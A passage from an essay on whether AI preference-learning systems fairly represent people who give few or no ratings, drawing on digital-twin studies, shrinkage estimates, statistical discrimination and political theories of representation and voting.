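Recruiting people can cost more than paying for their answers. At $11 per person, 300 people would cost $3,300 and 9,000 would cost $99,000. The organiser would pay each person less for a single comparison than for a full survey, but would still have to find and contact everyone.

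### Predicting missing answers with a language model

A developer can have a language model predict people's answers instead of asking for them. If the model has been given information about one real person, researchers call it that person's digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026) used an AI to interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their responses to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study of social attitudes, without seeing the answers it was predicting.

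*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025) collected about 500 answers from each of 2,058 people in the US, which took an average of 2.4 hours per person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) ran 19 new studies with many of the same people and compared their responses with those of their digital twins.

The table shows how accuracy changed with the information supplied. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues measured how close each answer was. On their measure, 100 per cent means no error, and an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 83 per cent. They also reported a correlation, which measures how well the twins reproduced differences between people.

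| Information about each person | Park: exact matches | Peng: closeness | Peng: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | – | – |
| Language model with no personal information | – | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| One fifth of the interview | 67.1% | – | – |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | – | – |
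| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | – | – |
| About 500 survey answers | – | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

For someone who has given no answers, a developer may have only demographic details. In Park and colleagues' test, predictions based on these were about one percentage point better than always guessing the most common answer. A fifth of the interview, or about 24 minutes, provided roughly three quarters of the improvement that the full interview made over demographics. Someone who has made two comparisons has supplied much less than that. The data a developer would be most likely to have about such a person are the mixed records companies already hold, but *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that published research has lacked twins built from such records.

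Park and colleagues found a clear gain from rich personal data. Peng and colleagues found that predictions based on 500 of a person's answers were no closer to that person's real responses than predictions based on demographics. The correlation with those responses was clearly higher but still weak. One likely reason for the difference between the two results is that Park and colleagues' interviews directly contained the answers to about a tenth of their survey questions and gave grounds for inferring another four tenths, whereas Peng and colleagues chose many new topics. Park and colleagues also found no gain from richer data when they predicted choices in economic games with real money. Park and colleagues' newer language model may explain part of the difference, although Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and saw little improvement. Park and two co-authors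 founded a company that develops such simulations.

A language model may not be necessary if other people have answered the same questions. In Park and colleagues' data, a conventional statistical method matched 72.6 per cent of responses after learning from other participants' answers and the rest of each person's survey answers. The language model, which had not seen other people's answers, matched 72.8 per cent.

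### Errors that make people look too alike

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a language model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated. The researchers compare this to excessive shrinkage. Under the n/(n + k) rule with k at 10, 500 answers to the same kind of question as the one being predicted would get 98 per cent of the weight. The twins were given 500 answers about other subjects and stayed close to the language model's defaults, which may not match the population's average.

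Park and colleagues' richest simulations were closer to the person than to the generic model, but their answers still varied only 87 per cent as much as real ones. The simulations also made political views too predictive of other attitudes. Richer data narrowed some gaps between groups. The difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographics alone to 2.7 with interviews and surveys.

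When a language model is told only someone's group, it may replace that person's views with a stereotype. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models could misportray a group by answering more like outsiders imagining its members than like the members themselves, and flatten it by giving answers that varied too little.

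Recent tests also show these problems. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew study published in September, found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A developer who used such twins to fill in a small group's missing answers could therefore make the group look more united, and more different from other groups, than it is.

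### Correcting predictions with real answers

A developer can reduce errors in a population estimate by asking some of the people directly. Suppose a language model predicts that 70 per cent of 9,000 people prefer A. The developer asks a random 300 of them, and 60 per cent say they prefer A. The model had predicted 68 per cent for those 300, which is eight points too high, so the developer lowers the estimate for all 9,000 by eight points, to 62 per cent.

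The better the predictions track differences between people, the more they add to the 300 real answers. With the average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, the best version of this correction makes 300 answers about as informative as 312. With a correlation of 0.6, they would be as informative as about 460. Peng and colleagues estimate that, without any correction, the twins' averages were roughly as accurate as the average of ten people's answers.

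The correction applies only to the total. The developer would still not know which of the other 8,700 predictions were wrong, so a system that used them to personalise its replies would make the same mistakes about the same people.

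## Is a person represented when the system infers their views from other people?

A system can correctly predict a woman's preferences from other people's answers even if she never agreed to this and cannot object. Suppose 90 per cent of a chatbot's users prefer thorough replies, and the system gives thorough replies to a woman who has never told it which of two replies she prefers. The replies have a 90 per cent chance of suiting her, but she would have received the same ones if she preferred brief replies. Political philosophers have long argued over a similar case, in which a legislature serves the interests of people who have no vote.

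### Burke on people without a vote

The classic account of virtual representation comes from the politician Edmund Burke, in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792). People are virtually represented, he wrote, when there is "a communion of interests, and a sympathy in feelings and desires" between them and those who act in their name, but whom they did not choose. Burke thought this was often better than electing a representative, because voters can choose badly, while shared interests and feelings seldom mislead.

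Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) illustrates the idea with Birmingham, which elected no members of Parliament. On Burke's view, the members for Bristol still represented Birmingham because they spoke for the trading interest and both were trading cities.

Shrinkage has a similar justification. A person's few answers are a noisy guide to what she wants, and other people's answers can be a better one. If the woman shares the tastes of the people who answer most, their comparisons may serve her better than her own.

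But Burke wrote the letter to argue that Irish Catholics should be able to vote. There were about two million of them, compared with 600,000 or 700,000 Protestants, and the law barred them from parliamentary elections. He held that virtual representation cannot last unless it has some basis in actual representation, and that Catholics lacked even virtual representation because the people in power were hostile to them.

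Burke also described what happened to people whom no candidate needed to please. In parts of Ireland in the 1760s, the authorities treated ordinary disturbances as conspiracies against the state, so they suspected and sometimes punished respectable Catholics who were not involved. Burke said this happened because Catholics "had no hold on the gentlemen who aspired to be popular representatives". Some landlords refused to let land to Catholics because a tenant without a vote was no use to them at elections.

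American colonists had raised a related objection in the 1760s, when defenders of British taxation claimed that the colonies had "virtual representation" in Parliament. The colonists replied that Britons without a vote had some protection because a law that hurt them would usually hurt voters and members of Parliament too, whereas a tax that fell only on Americans would hurt neither group.

The colonists' argument helps show which chatbot users can rely on other people's answers. If a new version gives muddled replies, frequent raters will mark them down, and the next round of training will probably correct the fault for everyone, including people who never rate anything. If the replies are too long only for people with uncommon tastes, frequent raters have no reason to mark them down. Virtual representation therefore protects people against faults everyone dislikes but does little for dissenters,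 and shrinkage already makes estimates of dissenters' views less accurate.

It is also harder today to say who shares whose interests. Burke recognised only a few broad interests, such as trade and farming, and Pitkin notes that he assigned just one to each place. Parvu (2010) points out in *The Avatars of virtual representation* that these categories are hard to replace with modern ones. A man may share most raters' taste for thorough replies but not their politics or sense of humour. Their answers could then represent him on thoroughness but misrepresent him on politics or humour.

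### Resembling people and acting for them

Pitkin argued that disagreements about representation often arise because people use the word in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises the main senses. In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the people represented, for example by sharing their background or experiences. In substantive representation, the representative acts on their behalf. Formalistic representation concerns the rules for how a representative gets the position (authorization) and how people can punish a representative who ignores their wishes (accountability).

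An estimate of someone's preferences can at most resemble that person. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes between acting for a person and portraying a person as something. On the slider from the earlier example, an estimate of +0.9 portrays a woman as someone who mildly prefers thorough replies. The portrait may be accurate, but an advertiser could use the same estimate to sell her things she will regret buying, and nobody would say that the advertiser represented her.

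Imitating someone perfectly can also be a poor way to act for them. Pitkin imagines attending a business conference on behalf of a man called Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones himself would give up on the figures and probably choose wrongly, but his representative has no duty to make the same mistake. Likewise, a chatbot user comparing two explanations of a tax rule may prefer the confident one even though it is wrong. A system that correctly predicted her preference and acted on it would leave her with the wrong tax bill.

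*Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, holds that a representative is not free to do whatever he thinks is best, even if imitation is not enough. It defines substantive representation as acting in people's interest in a manner responsive to their wishes, and adds that a representative should be neither an independent expert nor someone who merely carries out orders.

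By that standard, a chatbot can partly represent someone who has supplied no training data. If she asks for a shorter reply and gets one, the system has responded to her wishes, whatever it had inferred beforehand. But her request does not affect the alignment target. Other people's answers still determine what the system does when she gives no instruction, and which of her instructions it will refuse.

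Hiring raters who resemble the users does not guarantee that the raters will act on the users' behalf either. Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, describes a study of the New Hampshire legislature, which in the early 1970s had more women than any other in the United States. Most of these women did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who had little interest in a political career. A paid rater who follows a company's written instructions may likewise share a user's age, sex and home town without acting on her behalf.

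Mansbridge nevertheless argues that resemblance is valuable in some circumstances, such as when a group has good reason to mistrust outsiders and will speak more openly to one of its own. It is also valuable when a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning its members have not yet fully worked out or expressed what they want. Someone who has lived through the same experiences can then recognise what matters in a new situation.

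Inference from existing answers is least reliable in that second situation. Suppose deaf users begin relying on a chatbot to summarise phone calls. They may care about something that no earlier comparison tested, such as whether the summary records a caller's tone of voice. A model might guess this from what people have written elsewhere, or it might miss it, while a single deaf tester might mention it on the first day. That tester can reveal the problem without showing how many deaf users share it. Mansbridge makes a similar distinction between deliberation, where one person may be enough to bring in a perspective, and adding up votes, where the numbers on each side matter.

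### Surrogates who answer for people like them

A legislator elected elsewhere may argue for the views of a voter whose party always loses locally. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this surrogate representation. The voter cannot remove the legislator, so the arrangement fails the usual test of accountability. Mansbridge proposes judging it by how well the whole system works instead of by the relationship between one voter and one representative.

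Raters can be surrogates in much the same way. A man who likes replies in verse and has given only two comparisons has little influence of his own, but another rater with the same taste may have given 500. In a pooled model, the majority still outvotes them both. But a personalised model can use the 500 comparisons to learn what makes a good reply in verse, and then it needs only a few from the man to learn that he wants one.

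A data set as a whole could therefore serve low-volume raters well if it included people with each kind of taste in roughly the right proportions. The earlier evidence from Community Notes suggests that this does not happen by itself, because the most active raters there leaned a different way politically from raters as a whole. Raters also usually have no idea whose preferences a model will infer from their choices, whereas a legislator who speaks for people elsewhere often knows it and can explain her reasons to them.

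Accountability may matter less if representatives already want what the people they represent want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later argument by Mansbridge that political scientists have focused too much on punishing bad representatives and too little on selecting people with their own reasons to do the job well. A chatbot company has a commercial reason to please its users, but that reason is strongest for common preferences. If a change pleases 95 users in 100 and annoys five, the company may gain from making it, so the five still need a way to object.

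### Identical answers, different estimates

Shrinking each person's estimate toward the average of a group, instead of everyone's average, raises an additional objection. Educational testing has used this method for decades. Truman Kelley, an American specialist in educational statistics, gave the formula:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than luck. It has the same role as n/(n + k) in the earlier shrinkage formula.

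Suppose two pupils each score 70 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. One belongs to a group that averages 50, so her estimated true score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50, or 66. The other belongs to a group that averages 80, so his estimated true score is 72. If a college sets its cutoff at an estimate of 68, it will accept him and reject her, although they got the same mark.

Brennan (2022) warns in *Regressed Score Estimates* that Kelley's method conflicts with some traditional assumptions of test theory, including the assumption that a person's errors average out to zero. If the girl's true score is 70 and she takes many equivalent tests, her observed scores will average 70, but her Kelley estimates will average 66. This four-point error will persist unless the test becomes more reliable. The method is accurate on average for people in her group who score 70, but not for her in particular.

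The same thing can happen with comparisons. Suppose the slider population consists of two equally large groups, one averaging 0 and the other +2, so the overall average is still +1. The variance within each group is 3, compared with 4 in the whole population, which raises the half-weight number from 10 to 13.3. Anna belongs to the group that averages 0 and Beth to the group that averages +2. Each gives five answers that average −1, which suggests a preference for brief replies. Their own answers get 27 per cent of the weight, and their group's average gets the rest. Anna's estimate is −0.27 and Beth's is +1.18, so the system gives Anna brief replies and Beth thorough ones.

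Economists call this pattern statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps published an influential model of it in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). In the model, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they predict it from a test score and their beliefs about the applicant's group. Even if the employer dislikes no one, applicants with equal scores get different predictions when their groups have different averages, as with Kelley's formula.

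Phelps's model also produces unequal treatment when the groups have the same average but the test is less reliable for one of them. Suppose true ability averages 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10. If the test noise has a variance of 25 in the first group and 100 in the second, the employer should give a score a weight of 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An applicant who scores 70 then gets a prediction of 66 in the first group and 60 in the second. Low scorers benefit from the less reliable test, since a score of 30 leads to a prediction of 34 in the first group and 40 in the second. The predictions for each group still average 50, but people in the second group find it harder to show that they are exceptional.

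### The claim to be treated as an individual

Beth could complain that the system did not treat her as an individual. She gave exactly the same answers as Anna but got different replies because of what other people in her group like. Philosophers disagree about what treating someone as an individual requires.

In *"We Are All Different"* (2011), the Danish political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics about groups. Even predicting a person's next choice from their last five is a generalisation, since it assumes that people who chose one way before usually will again. On this view, a developer who knows a person's group and ignores that relevant information treats the person less as an individual.

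So the system's use of statistics does not by itself give Beth grounds to object. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), Lippert-Rasmussen instead explains what is wrong with discrimination mainly by the harm it does. An unwanted long reply wastes a little of Beth's time. The harm would be greater if a chatbot left out a medical treatment because it inferred from her group that she would not want to hear about it.

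Benjamin Eidelson, an American legal philosopher, strengthens the complaint in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He argues that treating people as individuals is a way of respecting their autonomy, their capacity to shape their own lives. It requires giving reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how a person has used that capacity. It also rules out predicting people's choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose for themselves.

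Shrinkage can satisfy the requirement about evidence, since five noisy answers deserve some weight and 27 per cent may be a reasonable amount. A developer would violate that requirement by keeping a record of 300 of Beth's choices and still guessing her preferences from her age. The requirement about belittling people applies to what the system does with its guess. It can start Beth with thorough replies and still treat her preference as an open question, but not if it refuses her request for brief replies on the ground that people like her don't really want them.

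A defender of group averages can reply that ignoring the group gives worse predictions for most people, which is true in the example. Shrinking toward the group average instead of the population average reduces the expected squared error from 2.67 to 2.18. It moves the estimate closer to the true score for about 59 per cent of people and further from it for the other 41 per cent.

The table shows what each method does for people whose true score is −1, who prefer brief replies.

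| Method | Chance of getting brief replies after five answers: group averaging 0 | Chance of getting brief replies after five answers: group averaging +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers only | 64% | 64% |
| Shrinkage toward the whole population | 36% | 36% |
| Shrinkage toward the group | 64% | 6% |

Using the group nearly eliminates Beth's chance of getting what she wants, but it restores Anna's chance to what it would be with her own answers alone. About four in five people with a true score of −1 belong to Anna's group, so a developer who ignores groups to be fair to Beth makes most of the people who share Beth's preference less likely to get what they want.

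This makes the choice difficult in the invented example, where group membership accounts for a quarter of the variation between people. The demographic groups discussed earlier account for much less, so a developer who leaves out age, sex and education loses very little accuracy and avoids Beth's complaint.

Groups based on shared tastes may explain more, and they are easier to defend on Eidelson's account. If a system places Beth among people who like thorough replies, the grouping reflects how she has acted only if it is based on her earlier choices rather than, say, her surname.

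### When everyone shares one average

Shrinking everyone toward the whole population's average removes Beth's complaint about Anna, because two people who give the same five answers get the same estimate. Nobody's estimate depends on assumptions about their sex or religion, so the method also avoids the insult people often see in a stereotype.

Their estimates could still be wrong. Under the population average, Anna and Beth both get +0.33 and both receive thorough replies that their answers suggest they don't want. This is a worse result for Anna than before. Equal treatment weakens the complaint by removing the comparison with someone luckier, but it does not give either woman's answers more weight relative to other people's.

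A population average also depends on which population the developer measured. Suppose a chatbot has users in Kenya and Canada, but nearly all its raters are Canadian. Shrinking the estimate of a Kenyan user's views toward the average for "everyone" then means shrinking it toward the views of Canadians. The developer has used the average of a group the user does not belong to, without naming that group.

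Differences between groups can also return less visibly, as in Phelps's case of the less reliable test. Suppose day workers typically give 30 answers each and night workers give five, because they have less free time when the system asks. Both groups average +1, and the half-weight number is 10. A day worker whose answers average −2 gets an estimate of −1.25, while a night worker with the same average gets 0. The system never recorded when anyone worked. It gave the night worker's answers less weight because there were fewer of them, which is statistically correct, but dissenting night workers will get the wrong replies more often than dissenting day workers.

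### Whether answering more gives people enough control

Burke's Catholics could not gain the vote by their own efforts, but a person whose views are estimated with shrinkage can change the estimate, because each answer she gives reduces the influence of other people's answers on it. If Beth can correct her estimate this way, it is provisional, and her complaint is weaker.

How much weaker depends on how many answers a person must give, and using group averages makes that number unequal. Anna and Beth both have a true score of −1. If the system shrinks their estimates toward the population average, each woman needs 11 answers before her expected estimate falls below zero. If it shrinks them toward their group averages, Anna's is already below zero after one answer, while Beth needs 27. Beth must give far more answers than Anna to get the same replies, only because other people in her group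 disagree with her.

Burke's remark about having a hold on representatives also suggests that people need a real opportunity to correct the system's guesses. Beth must know that the system has made a guess and that her answers can change it. Most people who receive a slightly unsuitable reply cannot tell whether it came from a guess about them or from a general fault. Some people, including small children, cannot answer at all, and others may reasonably not want to give a company a detailed record of their tastes in exchange for being understood. If the model has no feature for what a person cares about, no number of answers will correct it.

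Developers can make correction much easier by letting people state a preference directly. A setting for brief replies does in one step what would take Beth 27 comparisons, and the system can follow it without any shrinkage because an instruction is a request, not just evidence about her tastes. This works for preferences that people can put into words, but it helps less with the subtle ones that led developers to use comparisons.

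Beth's setting changes only the replies she receives. Authorization would require some say over the default, including how the developer combines people's answers and which groups, if any, it uses. If the developer does not count settings when it trains the next reward model, the next person with Beth's tastes will start from the same wrong guess.

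## Is it unfair to require a minimum amount of data?

A minimum-data rule is unfair if it takes away people's influence without making the result more accurate or secure, or if a method that excludes fewer people would work just as well. The same minimum can therefore be fair in one calculation and unfair in another that uses the same answers.

### The case against minimums

The argument that minimums are unfair has three premises:

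1. People whom an AI system affects have standing in its alignment target.
2. Standing should not depend on how much effort people make or on their means, such as free time, money or an internet connection.
3. A minimum-data rule makes standing depend on both.

If all three are true, the rule wrongs the people it leaves out.

The first premise applies the all-affected principle. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, define this as the view that people should have a say in every decision that affects their interests, and in no others. They base it on autonomy, the idea that people should direct their own lives, or at least share in making the collective decisions that shape them. Baum finds the same idea behind proposals to have AI systems follow society's views, and compares it to the American slogan "no taxation without representation".

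The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), defended the all-affected principle even though it seems to give everyone in the world a vote. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who could vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that it prevents the principle from settling where one group of voters ends and another begins, which was its original purpose.

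Other critics doubt that being affected by a decision is enough to entitle someone to a say in it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that the principle's defenders have not explained what is wrong with being affected by a decision one had no part in. A new bakery may ruin the one across the street, but few people think the older bakery's owner should have had a vote on whether the new one opened. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct and question a rival principle, which gives the vote to people who are subject to the law. Either principle could justify giving people a say in a public consultation that shapes legislation, but only the first could justify giving them a say in how a company's chatbot replies.

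Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that leaving can replace having a say only in large, anonymous groups, and only when the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in a complex way. This weakens a defense the company might offer, that unhappy customers can leave. Canceling a subscription shows that a customer is unhappy, but not that she wanted shorter replies, and a patient whose doctor relies on a chatbot has no subscription to cancel.

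Even a developer that rejects the all-affected principle may have a reason to worry about minimums. If it advertises a model as reflecting what users want, but the minimum excludes most of them, the claim is misleading.

The third premise needs correcting because people left out of a calculation can keep their standing if others in it stand in for them, as the opinion poll example showed. The argument therefore works only against rules whose users do nothing to make up for the missing answers.

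### Registration, literacy tests and unequal turnout

Some American states once required citizens to pass a literacy test before they could vote. The tests officially applied to everyone, but in the South officials used them mainly to keep Black citizens from voting. Voter registration demands less, and anyone eligible can complete it with enough time and paperwork. *The Problem of Low and Unequal Voter Turnout* (Lijphart, 1998) cites an estimate that burdensome registration lowered American turnout by 8 to 14 percentage points. It also cites Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's argument that such requirements function like the old property and literacy qualifications, because they mostly stop disadvantaged people from voting.

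Arend Lijphart argued in *Unequal Participation*, his 1996 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, that low turnout matters because less well-off citizens are less likely to vote, and people who don't vote have less influence. In the Netherlands in 1967, for example, when voting was compulsory, turnout was 93 per cent in the least educated of five groups and about 97 per cent in the two most educated. In the first election after compulsory voting ended in 1970, it was about 70 per cent in the two least educated groups and 87 per cent in the most educated.

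Unequal turnout may also affect policy. Carey and Horiuchi studied Venezuela, where compulsory voting ended in 1993, and found that the change increased income inequality. This evidence comes from one country, but it supports Lijphart's claim that equal turnout helps equalise influence.

Lijphart also notes that participation becomes more unequal as it demands more effort. Working on a campaign or contacting officials, for example, is more unequal than voting. If rating chatbot replies follows the same pattern, raising a minimum from one answer to 20 would make the group whose answers count smaller, better educated and better off. Paid rating might not follow the pattern, since it could attract people who need money.

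The people excluded by a minimum may not want anything different from those included. Lijphart acknowledges surveys, mainly from the United States, in which non-voters had much the same policy preferences as voters. He responds that people whom no party has mobilised may not yet have worked out what they want. That could be true of tax policy, but it is less convincing for a choice between two chatbot replies, which requires no political awareness. Critics of minimums therefore need to check whether frequent and occasional raters disagree.

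### Where the comparison with voting breaks down

When a developer is counting how many people prefer each reply, one comparison from a rater is as complete as one marked ballot, and discarding it is much like discarding a ballot. But one comparison is not nearly enough for a personalised model to learn what the rater wants in general. The analogy with literacy tests is therefore strong for counting preferences but weak for estimating one person's tastes.

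Even a large number of comparisons can miss part of a person's preference. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people attach conditions to what they want, such as accepting some behaviour only on request or only if it suits the user's age. A choice between two replies does not record these conditions. Neither does a ballot, since someone who likes one party's tax plans and another's school plans has to choose one party. A ballot still counts as complete because electoral law defines what a mark means.

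Incompleteness alone is not enough reason to throw away an answer. Electoral laws differ on whether to count incomplete ballots. In elections to Australia's House of Representatives, officials reject a ballot that ranks only three of eight candidates. In New South Wales state elections, they count such a ballot until its rankings run out. Conitzer and colleagues include partial rankings among the kinds of feedback that people could give an AI system.

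Minimum-data rules also differ from literacy tests in their purpose. Polis's designers were trying to map opinion more accurately, not to silence anyone. But a minimum can be worse than a registration rule in one way, because it discards answers people have already given and may not tell them. Someone who has not registered to vote finds out at the polling station, if not before.

### What two voting axioms allow

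Researchers in social choice theory judge voting methods by axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a method either has or lacks. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these axioms to AI systems.

Anonymity requires a method to ignore who the voters are. Suppose a rule needs seven votes from each person, and Maya has cast three while Tom has cast 30. The rule counts Tom's opinions and ignores Maya's, but it satisfies anonymity because the result would be the same if they had cast each other's votes. In an ordinary election, ignoring names also gives everyone equal weight because everyone fills in the same kind of ballot, but this no longer holds when people can submit different amounts. Pooling satisfies anonymity too, although it gives Tom ten times as much weight as Maya.

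Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can even satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody. They also question whether anonymity is the right requirement when an AI system affects some people more than others.

The participation axiom requires that taking part never leaves a person worse off than staying away. Some voting methods violate it, a failure theorists call the no-show paradox. In a simple count, requiring a minimum number of votes per person does not violate it. Maya's three votes change nothing, so they can't harm her, and once she reaches seven, her votes count for the options she chose. However, a rule that gave Maya no influence at all would also satisfy the axiom.

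A minimum number of votes per question can violate the axiom. Suppose a developer will change a chatbot's default style only if at least 100 people vote and most of them favour the change. With 60 votes for the change and 39 against, the old style stays because the total is one vote short. If one more opponent votes, the change passes by 60 to 40, so her vote brings about the result she opposed.

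Personalisation can also violate participation. In the Arena test described earlier, a model personalised from two of a person's comparisons predicted that person's choices less accurately than a pooled model. On average, people would have been better off if the system had ignored those two comparisons when choosing their replies. A minimum can prevent this by stopping the system from personalising on so few comparisons.

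### Defending minimums as protection against error and fraud

That result supports the best argument for a minimum, which is that acting on too little data harms the person who supplied it. If a woman's first two answers happen to favour brief replies, a system that relies on them may spend weeks giving her replies she dislikes. She would be better off with the default until the system has more evidence.

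This justifies waiting to personalise her replies, but it doesn't justify removing her answers from the data that determine the default, because a developer can keep them there while waiting. It also doesn't justify a sharp cutoff, since shrinkage would give her first two answers a small effect instead of none.

Another defence is that minimums deter fake accounts. If one vote is enough, someone with 1,000 fake accounts can pass as 1,000 people by casting 1,000 votes. If each account needs seven votes, they must cast 7,000, and the fakes are easier to detect because many accounts voting the same way on the same seven questions will look suspicious.

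But a program that casts one vote a second can finish 7,000 votes in under two hours, while an honest participant has limited time and patience. A small minimum may therefore stop more real people than fake ones. Checking that each account belongs to a different person addresses the problem more directly, although it can exclude people too, as X's phone-number requirement does. A developer who relies on a minimum alone has done little of what Baum argues is needed to counter manipulation, which is governance as well as ethical judgement about which attempts to influence an AI system's values are acceptable.

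### Did people who stayed silent choose to?

Suppose a chatbot asks a man which of two replies he prefers, and he closes the window. He understood the question and had time to answer, but didn't care. It seems respectful to accept that instead of pressing him for an opinion or inventing one. Counting people who don't care may also make the result worse. *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* argues, against Lijphart, that forcing uninterested or uninformed people to vote increases the share of random votes.

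Random votes are more likely to change the result of a small count than a large one. Suppose 1,000 people answer sincerely and 55 per cent choose A over B, while another 1,000 click at random. The random clicks will usually narrow A's percentage lead, but the chance that they put B ahead is less than one in 1,000. With 100 people of each kind, it is about 14 per cent. Random answers are therefore a real problem in small samples and close contests. A minimum is a crude way to remove them, because it can keep someone who clicks at random 50 times and exclude someone who gives two careful answers.

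Unlike the man who closed the window, most people excluded by a minimum did answer, and the rule discarded their answers. It is wrong to treat someone who cast three votes as having chosen to stay silent.

Lijphart calls non-voting a form of free riding, because non-voters enjoy the benefits of democracy without contributing, and he supports mandatory voting. A chatbot user who never rates a reply similarly benefits from other people's ratings. But the duty to help a company improve its product seems much weaker than the duty to vote, especially for paying customers.

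### Should people with more at stake have more say?

The most serious moral defence of unequal influence is that some people have more at stake in a decision than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power should be proportional to a person's stake, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. They argue that equal votes are fair only when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. Otherwise, people with little at stake can outvote people with much more.

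Suppose 40 people would each gain 3 units of well-being from a proposal and 60 would each lose 1. The proposal loses an ordinary vote by 60 to 40. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, it passes by 120 to 60. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that, when everyone votes according to their interests, the option with the greater total benefit always wins under this kind of weighting. The calculation can also give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

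They add that low turnout sometimes has the same effect. If all 40 supporters vote and more than a third of the 60 opponents stay home, the proposal passes without special weights. A defender of minimums could argue that data from volunteers works this way too. People who use a chatbot all day have more reason to rate its replies, so a rule that favours frequent raters would favour people with more at stake.

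This defence works only if people with more at stake give more answers, and often they don't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a data set from 3,603 annotators in five countries, who were paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, to give their own opinions. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, but some completed many more. Someone who works twice as long will usually supply about twice as many comparisons, even if the finished system will never affect them. A person whose benefits claim depends on an AI system may have supplied none. Volunteers who rate often may do so because they feel strongly, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that strong feelings are not enough to justify extra power.

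The principle that people should have power in proportion to their stake also counts against cutoffs, because it implies that everyone with a stake should have some power, however small. A minimum gives people just below it no power, which is proportional only if they have nothing at stake. At most, the principle supports giving more weight to the answers of people with more at stake.

Those weights would have to change from one question to another. Angell and Huseby argue that a person's weight in each decision should depend only on how much that decision affects them. In their example, three people each care greatly about a different proposal and slightly oppose the other two. All three proposals fail with equal votes but pass when votes are weighted by stakes. Deaf users might similarly deserve extra weight on how a chatbot summarises phone calls, but not on how it writes poems. Rating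 500 answers about programming does not show that someone has a greater stake in how the system discusses religion.

Angell and Huseby object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's measure of stakes, which is linked to social justice, could give more weight to a badly off person whom a decision barely affects than to a well-off person whose plans depend on it. They also reject a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, which each person could divide among the decisions that affect them. Giving every rater equal weight, as described earlier, comes close to that proposal. Equal weighting may still be the most practical choice, because measuring everyone's stakes would require a great deal of private information, as Angell and Huseby acknowledge.

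A related defence is that people become better judges the more they answer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that expertise gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests, and that experts should gain influence by persuading others. They allow a possible exception when people all want the same thing and differ only in how much they know. Community Notes, where people judge whether a note is accurate, therefore has a better case for requiring a record of good judgement than a developer asking people whether they like brief replies.

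### People who could not answer, declined or wanted privacy

Every method that learns from people's answers needs at least one answer from each person. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tries to make training more democratic by choosing raters through sortition, or selection by lot, to match the population. It still drops participants in the PRISM data set who completed the opening survey but had no recorded conversations. A developer's obligations to people who gave no answers depend on why they gave none.

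About a quarter of humanity is under 15, according to Baum, and many of those children are too young to judge a chatbot's replies. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept age limits on voting, because most children become competent at similar ages and a limit that everyone outgrows carries no stigma. But they hold that a child's interests should keep their full weight, with trustees using the share of power that the child cannot use. The best trustee depends on the decision. Parents know their own child's immediate needs well, but teachers and psychologists may know more about education. On broad political questions, the whole electorate can act as trustee.

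Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat people with severe cognitive disabilities in a similar way, but warn that societies often assume too quickly that disabled people can't speak for themselves. People should have as much direct power as they can use, with a trustee holding only the rest. A developer could therefore first offer spoken questions, pictures or help from a supporter. Lowering a minimum from seven answers to one could help someone who can manage two comparisons, but not someone who can't make any.

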